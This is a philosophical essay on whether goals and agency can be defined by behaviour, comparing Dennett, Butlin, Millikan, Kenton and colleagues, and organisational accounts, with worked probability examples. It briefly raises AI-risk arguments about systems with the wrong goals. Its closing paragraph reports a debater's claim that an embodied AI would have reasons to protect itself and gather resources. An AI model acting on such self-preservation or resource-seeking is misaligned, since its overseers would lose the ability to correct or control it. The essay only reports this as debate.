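Whether it helps to explain behaviour by a goal depends partly on what we already know. A child who has never heard of switches may do best by thinking of a thermostat as wanting warmth. Dennett can say that a shorter mechanical description exists even if the child doesn't know it, so the child's ignorance doesn't make the goal more real. But then nobody can be certain that a goal is the best explanation, since there may be a short mechanical description that no one has found yet.

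### Why the predictions should keep working

Dennett's test for attributing a goal is whether the attribution predicts behaviour, but passing the test does not explain why the predictions should keep succeeding. Suppose a rat has made fifty trips through a maze in which the cheese was always in the north-east corner. "It wants the cheese" and "it wants the north-east corner" both fit all fifty trips, but they predict different behaviour if somebody moves the cheese.

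A supporter can correctly answer that goals depend on possible outputs as well as actual ones, so there is already a fact about what the rat *would* do. But an observer predicting the next trip knows only about the first fifty trips.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer jbkjr, defends Dennett's account of what makes something an agent. In a comment on it, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the account cannot support arguments about the dangers of AI. Those arguments often say that an AI system might do something new and catastrophic because it has the wrong goal. But suppose that having a goal only means that the intentional stance reliably predicts the system's behaviour. Shah asks why its predictions should stay reliable in circumstances unlike any that people have observed. He thinks an answer has to come from elsewhere, such as details of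 the mechanism, trends in the evidence, or what is known about how such systems learn.

jbkjr replied that an observer can require an attribution of goals to hold in new situations as well as old ones. To explain *why* it holds, the observer needs further assumptions about how the system works inside, but these support the intentional stance rather than replace it. Shah agreed with this. The definition of a goal can therefore remain purely behavioural even though the grounds for relying on one in an unfamiliar setting cannot. The doctor who consulted a language model about an unusual patient was in the same position.

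Dennett's partial explanation is that evolution and learning tend to produce systems that follow good rules, because systems that follow bad ones fail or change. This gives us a reason to expect sensible behaviour in conditions like those that shaped the system. The explanation does not help much with the rat, because throughout its training, going to the north-east corner was as good a rule as looking for cheese.

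### Comparing an agent with a device

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* directly, by which output it gives for each input, and an *agent* by what it is trying to achieve. An observer then uses Bayes' rule to compare the two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(behaviour if agent) / P(behaviour if device)

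Suppose an object on a grid can move in four directions. Under the agent hypothesis, it is heading for a certain square, and each of its next ten moves has a probability of 0.9. Under the device hypothesis, it moves at random, so each move has a probability of 0.25. Each move therefore favours the agent hypothesis by a factor of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and ten moves favour it by 3.6^10, or about 366,000. Even if the observer initially thinks an agent is a thousand times less likely than a device, the final odds are about 366 to 1 in favour of an agent.

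This result depends on the target having been chosen in advance, because any path perfectly achieves the goal of following that exact path. The observer can guard against goals invented afterwards by dividing the probability of the agent hypothesis among all the possible goals. With a hundred equally likely target squares, only one of which fits the moves, the odds fall to roughly 4 to 1.

The result also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the target is due east, a device that goes east 90% of the time explains the ten moves equally well, and the odds remain at 1 to 1,000. The experimenter can separate the two hypotheses by moving the target north of the object. Suppose the object's next three moves are all northward. The agent hypothesis still gives each move a probability of 0.9, but the device hypothesis gives each only about 0.033, a third of the remaining 10%. Each move therefore multiplies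 the odds for the agent hypothesis by 27, and after three moves they are about 20 to 1.

### Scoring how goal-directed something is

Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a different question, which is how far a goal helps to predict what a system does. They call their answer *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a given goal, it works roughly as follows:

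1. Consider models that pursue the goal with different degrees of consistency but are otherwise as random as possible.
2. Choose the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.
3. Compare its predictions with a guess that treats every option as equally likely.

The score for each choice is the average value of:

log₂ (probability according to the chosen model / probability according to the even guess)

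An object that moves towards its target 90% of the time, and otherwise moves in the other three directions equally often, scores about 1.37 bits per move. It would score the maximum of 2 bits if it always moved towards the target, and zero if it moved at random. A system also scores zero for any outcome it cannot influence, so a spectator does not count as pursuing a victory that only the players can bring about.

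The score compares a system's behaviour with random behaviour, not with the simplest mechanical rule, so it does not test whether the system is an agent rather than a device. The object that always goes east scores 2 bits for the goal of getting as far east as possible, and a reliable thermostat can score the full 1 bit for each choice between on and off. A system can therefore be perfectly goal-directed by this measure even when the intentional stance offers no advantage over describing its mechanism.

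### Agency and the frame of reference

Each calculation begins with decisions about what to count as the system, its options and its possible goals. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues (2025) argue that these decisions are unavoidable. They take agency to be the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. An agent is supposed to be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt, and they argue that each of these four properties depends on a frame of reference.

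If we count a thermostat alone as the system, the furnace is part of the surroundings it acts on, but if we count the whole house, the furnace is part of a system that regulates its own temperature. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on whether we trace them back to its switch or to the person who chose the setting. We also need some principle for deciding which goals count, since a rock perfectly achieves the goal of staying where it is. A device that switches between "on" and "off" adapts if we take its normal behaviour to be staying on, but not if we take it to be following a fixed rule for switching.

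Agency can depend on the observer's frame and still be objective. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements are objectively true. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, and they know which quantities stay the same in every frame. But nobody has comparable rules for agency, so two observers who use different frames may have no way to combine their results.

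### Goals as part of a system's outputs

On all these accounts, whether a system has a goal depends on what it does and would do, once someone has fixed the frame and the alternatives. A chess program and a lookup table that make exactly the same moves would therefore have the same goals. Dennett's description of the moves would be equally short for both, and Orseau and his colleagues would calculate the same odds. Goals of this kind do not support the process view, because they cannot distinguish two systems that the performance view treats alike.

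Goals read off from behaviour do not add a criterion for intelligence to the performance view. Saying that a system has such goals describes a pattern in its outputs, and the performance view already covers every such pattern. If a definition requires flexible behaviour that reaches the same outcome from varied starting points, adding that the system must have a goal changes very little.

Goals do not separate intelligence from other abilities either. A stomach and a thermostat both have goals to a slight degree, and a person has them to a very high degree. The difference is large, but it is a difference in how much an observer gains by mentioning a goal. A few feedback rules describe how the stomach controls its acid, while there is no practical way to predict where a traveller will be next Tuesday without knowing where she wants to go.

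The immune system falls somewhere in between. "It tries to get rid of intruders" usefully summarises many chemical reactions, and lets us correctly predict a response to substances that no animal has met before. So anyone who denies that the immune system has goals *of its own* must mean more by "goal" than a pattern in behaviour.

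## Goals that depend on causes, history or norms

Someone who denies that the immune system has goals of its own may think that having a goal depends on why a system behaves as it does. On this view, two wholly physical systems could have the same outputs even though only one of them had a goal.

### Triggering and structuring causes

The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from a worry close to Kim's exclusion argument. Suppose a man goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge. A biologist could explain every movement of his legs by nerve impulses and muscle contractions, without mentioning beer. Dretske's answer is that the two explanations address different questions, as Lockery and Stich (1989) explain in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*.

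They imagine a house in which the thermostat controls the garage door. On a warm day, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the door opens. The rising temperature is the *triggering cause*, but it does not explain why the thermostat is connected to the garage door rather than the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or wanted to let the dog out in warm weather. Whatever led the owner to wire it this way is the *structuring cause*. Two houses could have identical wiring for different reasons, and their doors would open at the same temperatures.

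The owner already has goals, so this example cannot explain what a goal is. Dretske argued that learning can do the owner's job. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on:

1. At first the light produces some state in the rat's brain, but that state has no effect on the rat's paw.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives.
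3. Pressing in the dark brings nothing, so the brain state that goes with the light gradually gains control of the paw.
4. From then on, the light triggers the state and the state triggers the press.

The state gained control because it indicates that the light is on. Dretske concludes that the state now has the function of indicating this, and that it is a simple belief. He takes a desire to be a state that makes some result rewarding, as hunger makes food rewarding. He argues in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* that facts about what a state represents can be structuring causes of behaviour even though biological events trigger it.

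This means the rat in the maze wanted the cheese on its fifty trips to the north-east corner, because the cheese, not the corner, strengthened the habit. But we still cannot tell where the rat will go if somebody moves the cheese. That depends on the connections that training left in its brain, and the rat may well run to the old corner.

Lockery and Stich find that Dretske's account fits what neuroscientists know about simple conditioning quite well but misses necessary features of human mental representation. For example, most people who believe that the Sun is a star have never learned to make any particular movement because of that belief.

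### Learning from later consequences

Dennett asked why the connections had to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could produce the same ones. One reply is that without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would count as agents. For example, the scarlet gilia's flowers change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have some internal state that tracks the season and causes the change. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, finds this reply unsatisfying by itself but accepts the requirement for the sake of argument.

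Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories through training that compared its answers with the correct labels. It presumably developed an internal pattern that occurred when the picture showed a panda, and the pattern came to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. This meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, since its answers have no effect on which picture comes next.

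Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning how much an output contributes to success later on. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can have this sensitivity. In one common method, the system keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation, and corrects it by:

error = reward + γ × (estimate for the best next action) − (estimate for this action)

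The number γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for opening a locked door and nothing for picking up the key. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and it corrects each error in full. The first time it opens the door, its estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for picking up the key rises to 9. The robot now values picking up the key because it leads to the door, even though picking it up has never brought a reward directly.

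Engineers could record what this robot does in every situation and train a second network to copy it, by the method used for AlexNet. The two would then have the same outputs. Butlin argues that the copy is not an agent, because being an agent depends on a system's history as well as its current dispositions. The key's usefulness shaped the first robot's behaviour directly but the copy's only through the recorded examples. Block similarly held that the only intelligence his conversation table showed was that of its programmers.

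If both systems go on learning, they will eventually behave differently. When someone removes the lock, the robot can discover that it no longer needs the key, but the copy needs new examples. However, Butlin also counts a system as an agent after engineers have switched off its learning. The robot and the copy could then be identical in every working part and differ only in their pasts. That difference is physical, so premise 3 of the argument from shared mechanism overlooks it, though knowing about it would not help anyone predict what either system will do.

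Butlin's account gives a possible reason to deny that the immune system has goals of its own. The immune system multiplies the cells that bind an intruder, but it doesn't seem to learn to make one response for the sake of a later one. Butlin also denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. This leaves open whether today's leading models are agents, because developers also train them with rewards on tasks that take many steps.

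### Selected functions and Swampman

Ruth Millikan bases purposes on natural selection. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the heart's function and making the noise is not. A function also sets a standard that an organ can fail to meet. For example, a diseased heart that cannot pump blood is still supposed to do so.

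Millikan's theory also has to cover desires that our distant ancestors did not have, such as wanting a mobile phone. Evolution selected the mechanisms by which people learn and form desires. On her account, the purpose of a new desire comes from what those mechanisms are for.

Something can persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin repeats the example of a leaking gas hose that stays broken because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people is not the leak's function. A defensible theory therefore has to say which histories give something a function, and Butlin includes natural selection and learning from feedback.

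Functions acquired through selection do not separate intelligence from digestion, because the stomach has them too. Butlin therefore distinguishes functions from goals, since the heart has a function but is not an agent.

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a case that tests every historical account. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson and by coincidence turns a dead tree into his exact physical replica. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On Millikan's account, his heart does not have the function of pumping blood, and his apparent desires have no purposes. He also has no beliefs or desires on Dretske's account. Davidson himself thought that Swampman could not mean anything by his words, or recognise the friends, since he had never met them.

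Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Many people find this hard to believe. If Swampman hurries to the station, saying that he wants to catch the train predicts his behaviour as well as it would have predicted Davidson's. Dretske's account would allow Swampman to have beliefs and desires once he has learned enough, although he might behave much as before.

Millikan replies that she is describing what purposes are in the actual world, as chemists describe what water is, and need not cover every imaginable case. That is reasonable, since no Swampman will ever exist. In real organisms, history and structure go together, so an animal's past is excellent evidence of how its brain works. Swampman matters because he has the structure without the history, and what he does next depends only on his structure and surroundings. Block's process view leads to a different conclusion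 about him than Millikan's does. If an accidental lookup table would be just as stupid as one that programmers wrote, an accidental duplicate of a thinker should be just as intelligent as the original.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks all the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

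They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can head left or right, but there is ice, so it sometimes slides the opposite way. The cheese is usually on the right. The mouse's chance of getting it depends on both facts:

| Chance that cheese is on the right | Chance of slipping | Success if it heads right | Success if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
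| 90% | 25% | 70% | 30% |
| 10% | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| 90% | 75% | 30% | 70% |

The mouse counts as an agent if it heads right in the first case and, given time to learn about the change, heads left in the others. Changing the consequences of its actions can also reveal its goal, which watching fifty ordinary trips could not. Suppose the experimenters now hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. A mouse that wants only cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice. If the mouse still adjusts to reach the right-hand square, it values the square for its own sake.

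Suppose someone replaces the heater controlled by a thermostat with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat still switches the machine on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent by itself under the definition. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that designed it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

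Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process adapts, but the system generally stops adapting once engineers freeze it. Butlin counts the frozen system as an agent because its behaviour came from the right kind of learning. Models that now work out the rules of unfamiliar games as they play are harder to dismiss as agents on either account. Even with its weights fixed, such a model changes its behaviour when an action has an unexpected effect, so it seems to meet Kenton and colleagues' definition without help from its developers.

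A defender of the performance view can accept much of this, because what the mouse *would* do after learning about a change is one of its possible outputs. The definition goes beyond outputs only when it includes the process that created the system. Two thermostats might be exactly alike, one designed by engineers and the other assembled by an accident like the one that made Swampman. Only the first belongs to a larger system that would have adapted. But it seems more natural to say that the engineers had the goal than that the thermostat did.

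The definition also depends on how an investigator describes the situation. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the description leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal. Their algorithm also needs a causal model with separate variables for mechanisms, such as the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that a modeller can express essentially the same causal model with or without those variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent in one version but not the other. This supports the argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can identify agents without first choosing a frame of reference.

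### Systems that maintain themselves

*What makes biological organisation teleological?* (Mossio and Bich, 2014) identifies an organism's goal with the conditions of its own existence, which its activity helps to maintain. This goal is intrinsic, and it sets a standard for the organism's behaviour, because an organism that fails to meet it ceases to exist. An animal that gets too cold dies, for example, whereas nothing happens to a thermostat if the room gets too cold. A knife's goal is extrinsic, because its purpose is to cut things for whoever made or uses it, not to maintain itself.

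Not every circular process qualifies. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and water from the sea forms clouds that bring more rain, but the water cycle does not produce the slopes that direct the rivers. In an organism, the parts that direct its processes are products of those same processes. Blood vessels direct the blood, for example, and the blood carries the materials needed to maintain the vessels. Mossio and Bich call such parts *constraints* and this mutual dependence *closure*.

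On this approach, functions do not depend on the past. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines a thing's function by the part it plays in closure. A heart's function is to pump because pumping helps maintain the organism that maintains the heart. Swampman's heart would therefore have a function from its first beat. Mossio and Bich also object that explanations by natural selection assume there are already organisms that can keep themselves alive.

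*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) uses the organisational view to deny that AI systems can be agents. All organisms manufacture themselves, and their primary goal is to stay alive, whereas an algorithm's goals ultimately come from outside. The paper holds that even the smartest language model cannot set its own goals. But people get many of their goals from parents and teachers, and those goals are still their own, so the argument has to rest on self-maintenance rather than on where a goal comes from.

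Engineers might also be able to build machines that maintain themselves. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes machines that grow by consuming other machines. According to Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, they can also repair and improve themselves with material from their surroundings. Reusing parts of other robots is far simpler than a cell making its own enzymes, but the work suggests that self-maintenance comes in degrees and that machines can have some of it.

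Supporters of the organisational view can accept this. Mossio and Bich concede that if closure occurred outside biology, intrinsic goals would occur there too, though they expect that any system complex enough would be at the edge of life. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) likewise treats internal purposes as one sign among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine. Some non-living systems may already meet the standard. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (García-Valdecasas, 2021) objects that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction produces its own catalyst, meets the defining conditions of theories based on self-production. Mossio and Bich set stricter conditions partly to exclude such simple cases.

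The accounts agree about ordinary human adults but divide other cases differently. Some of these verdicts apply an account to a case that its supporters do not discuss:

| System | Butlin: learned from later consequences | Kenton and colleagues: would adapt | Mossio and Bich: maintains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swampman | Not at first | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet gilia | No | Probably not by itself | Yes |
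| System trained by rewards, then frozen | Yes | Usually only with its training process | No |
| Thermostat | No | Only with its design process | No |

The organisational view helps least in separating intelligence from digestion. The stomach helps maintain the organism that maintains it, so on this view digestion fully has a purpose, as do the chemical processes in a bacterium. Yet a person on hunger strike pursues a goal that harms her body. Supporters can answer that only living things have goals, even if some of those goals threaten survival, but then self-maintenance does not explain why she has this goal. López-Díaz and Gershenson come closer to describing intelligence when they reserve "agency" for systems that anticipate possible futures and adjust how they deal with their surroundings. However, anticipation then distinguishes the hunger striker from her stomach, and self-maintenance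 does not.

### Reasons and mistakes

The philosopher John McDowell thinks that no account of this sort can explain what it is to act for a reason. He accepts that human beings are animals made of ordinary matter, with no immaterial soul. His position, a *non-reductive naturalism*, is that reasoning is part of nature but descriptions of causes cannot replace descriptions of reasons.

If a woman takes the bus because she thinks the trains are on strike, her reason helps us predict what she will do. It also presents her action as sensible, and we can criticize her if the strike ended yesterday. McDowell, following Wilfrid Sellars, says that reasons belong to a "space of reasons", in which people justify what they think and do. Children enter it through ordinary upbringing, as they learn a language and learn to respond to reasons. McDowell calls the result "second nature".

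A worn adding machine shows why causes might not be enough. Suppose it gives 11 as the sum of 7 and 5. A complete description of its wheels explains this answer as well as a description of a working machine would explain 12. If we say that the machine calculates whatever its wheels produce, it never makes a mistake. To call 11 an error, we also have to assume that the machine is *supposed* to add.

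On this view, reasoning is a separate category because its conclusions can be justified or unjustified, even though it involves no separate substance. A stomach can fail to digest a meal, but it doesn't draw conclusions that need justifying. A complete physical explanation of the brain would not remove this difference, because it would not establish which conclusions were justified.

In a 2021 online debate with several reductionists, a defender of this position distinguished explaining how something came about from explaining what it *is*. Brain science and evolution may explain why people believe a theorem, for example, but not why the theorem is true. In the same way, scientists might discover everything that enables people to think without explaining what thinking is.

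The reductionists replied that people developed gradually from a cloud of hydrogen. The size of the human genome limits how much complexity people can inherit, and a child can take in and process only so much information before adulthood. They concluded that a finite physical process must be able to reason, whatever reasoning is. In their view, the lack of a good explanation may show only that neuroscience is young, and researchers who could watch a detailed simulation of a working brain might develop new concepts.

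The defender accepted that humans have a causal history, and even that engineers might build intelligent machines without a general theory of mind. But the defender argued that anyone who tries to reduce norms to causes faces a dilemma. Either the causal account already contains a norm, perhaps hidden in a word like "fitness" or "information", and so assumes what needs explaining, or it contains no norms and so provides no way to distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect.

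Millikan's theory is the best reply to this dilemma for biological functions. It treats "the heart is supposed to pump" as a claim about what past hearts did and why animals with such hearts left descendants. That claim contains no further "supposed to", but it still allows for a heart that malfunctions. For the adding machine, a reductionist can appeal to what its makers chose the wheels to do, provided that the makers' intentions can eventually be explained in a similar way.

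A critic can press the point with a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its ancestors' surroundings were usually flies. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake if snapping is for catching food, but not if it is for catching small, dark, moving things. Saying that it is for catching food because food is *good* for frogs would bring a norm back in. Millikan can instead answer that only the food helped the ancestors survive, so only the food explains why frogs snap. This seems a fair answer, although not every case will be so clear. Some traits also spread by chance, and their success then gives them no function.

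The critic has a stronger reply when it comes to reasons. Evolution may have selected a craving for sugar because it led people to eat energy-rich food. Someone who knows this can still ask whether she ought to have another biscuit, and the function of her craving doesn't answer that. A theory of functions may therefore explain what it means for a craving to work properly without explaining what it means for an action to be justified.

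A reductionist can say that asking such questions is something brains do. People compare a craving with their other desires, foresee the results and consider what they could defend to others. On this view, a full scientific explanation of these processes would leave out nothing that affects what anyone does. The non-reductionist can agree and still insist that the explanation leaves out whether a person's conclusion was right. No experiment seems likely to settle this, because both sides expect the same behaviour.

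This makes the category different from those that Fodor defended in economics and psychology, which are justified because they support laws, such as Gresham's. Norms specify what someone should conclude, which is not always what she will conclude. But the capacity to respond to reasons does support predictions, since a person who corrects one belief in response to new evidence will probably correct others too. Scientists can study that capacity causally, even if they need norms to say which changes are corrections.

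The defender in the 2021 debate also thought that anything with a mind like ours would probably need a mortal body, limited resources and something like a childhood. One of the reductionists replied that an AI system acting in the physical world would have its own reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Even if norms are irreducible, something without a body and childhood like ours could still be able to follow them. McDowell holds that people learn to respond to reasons through training, and his account leaves open what else could learn to do so.
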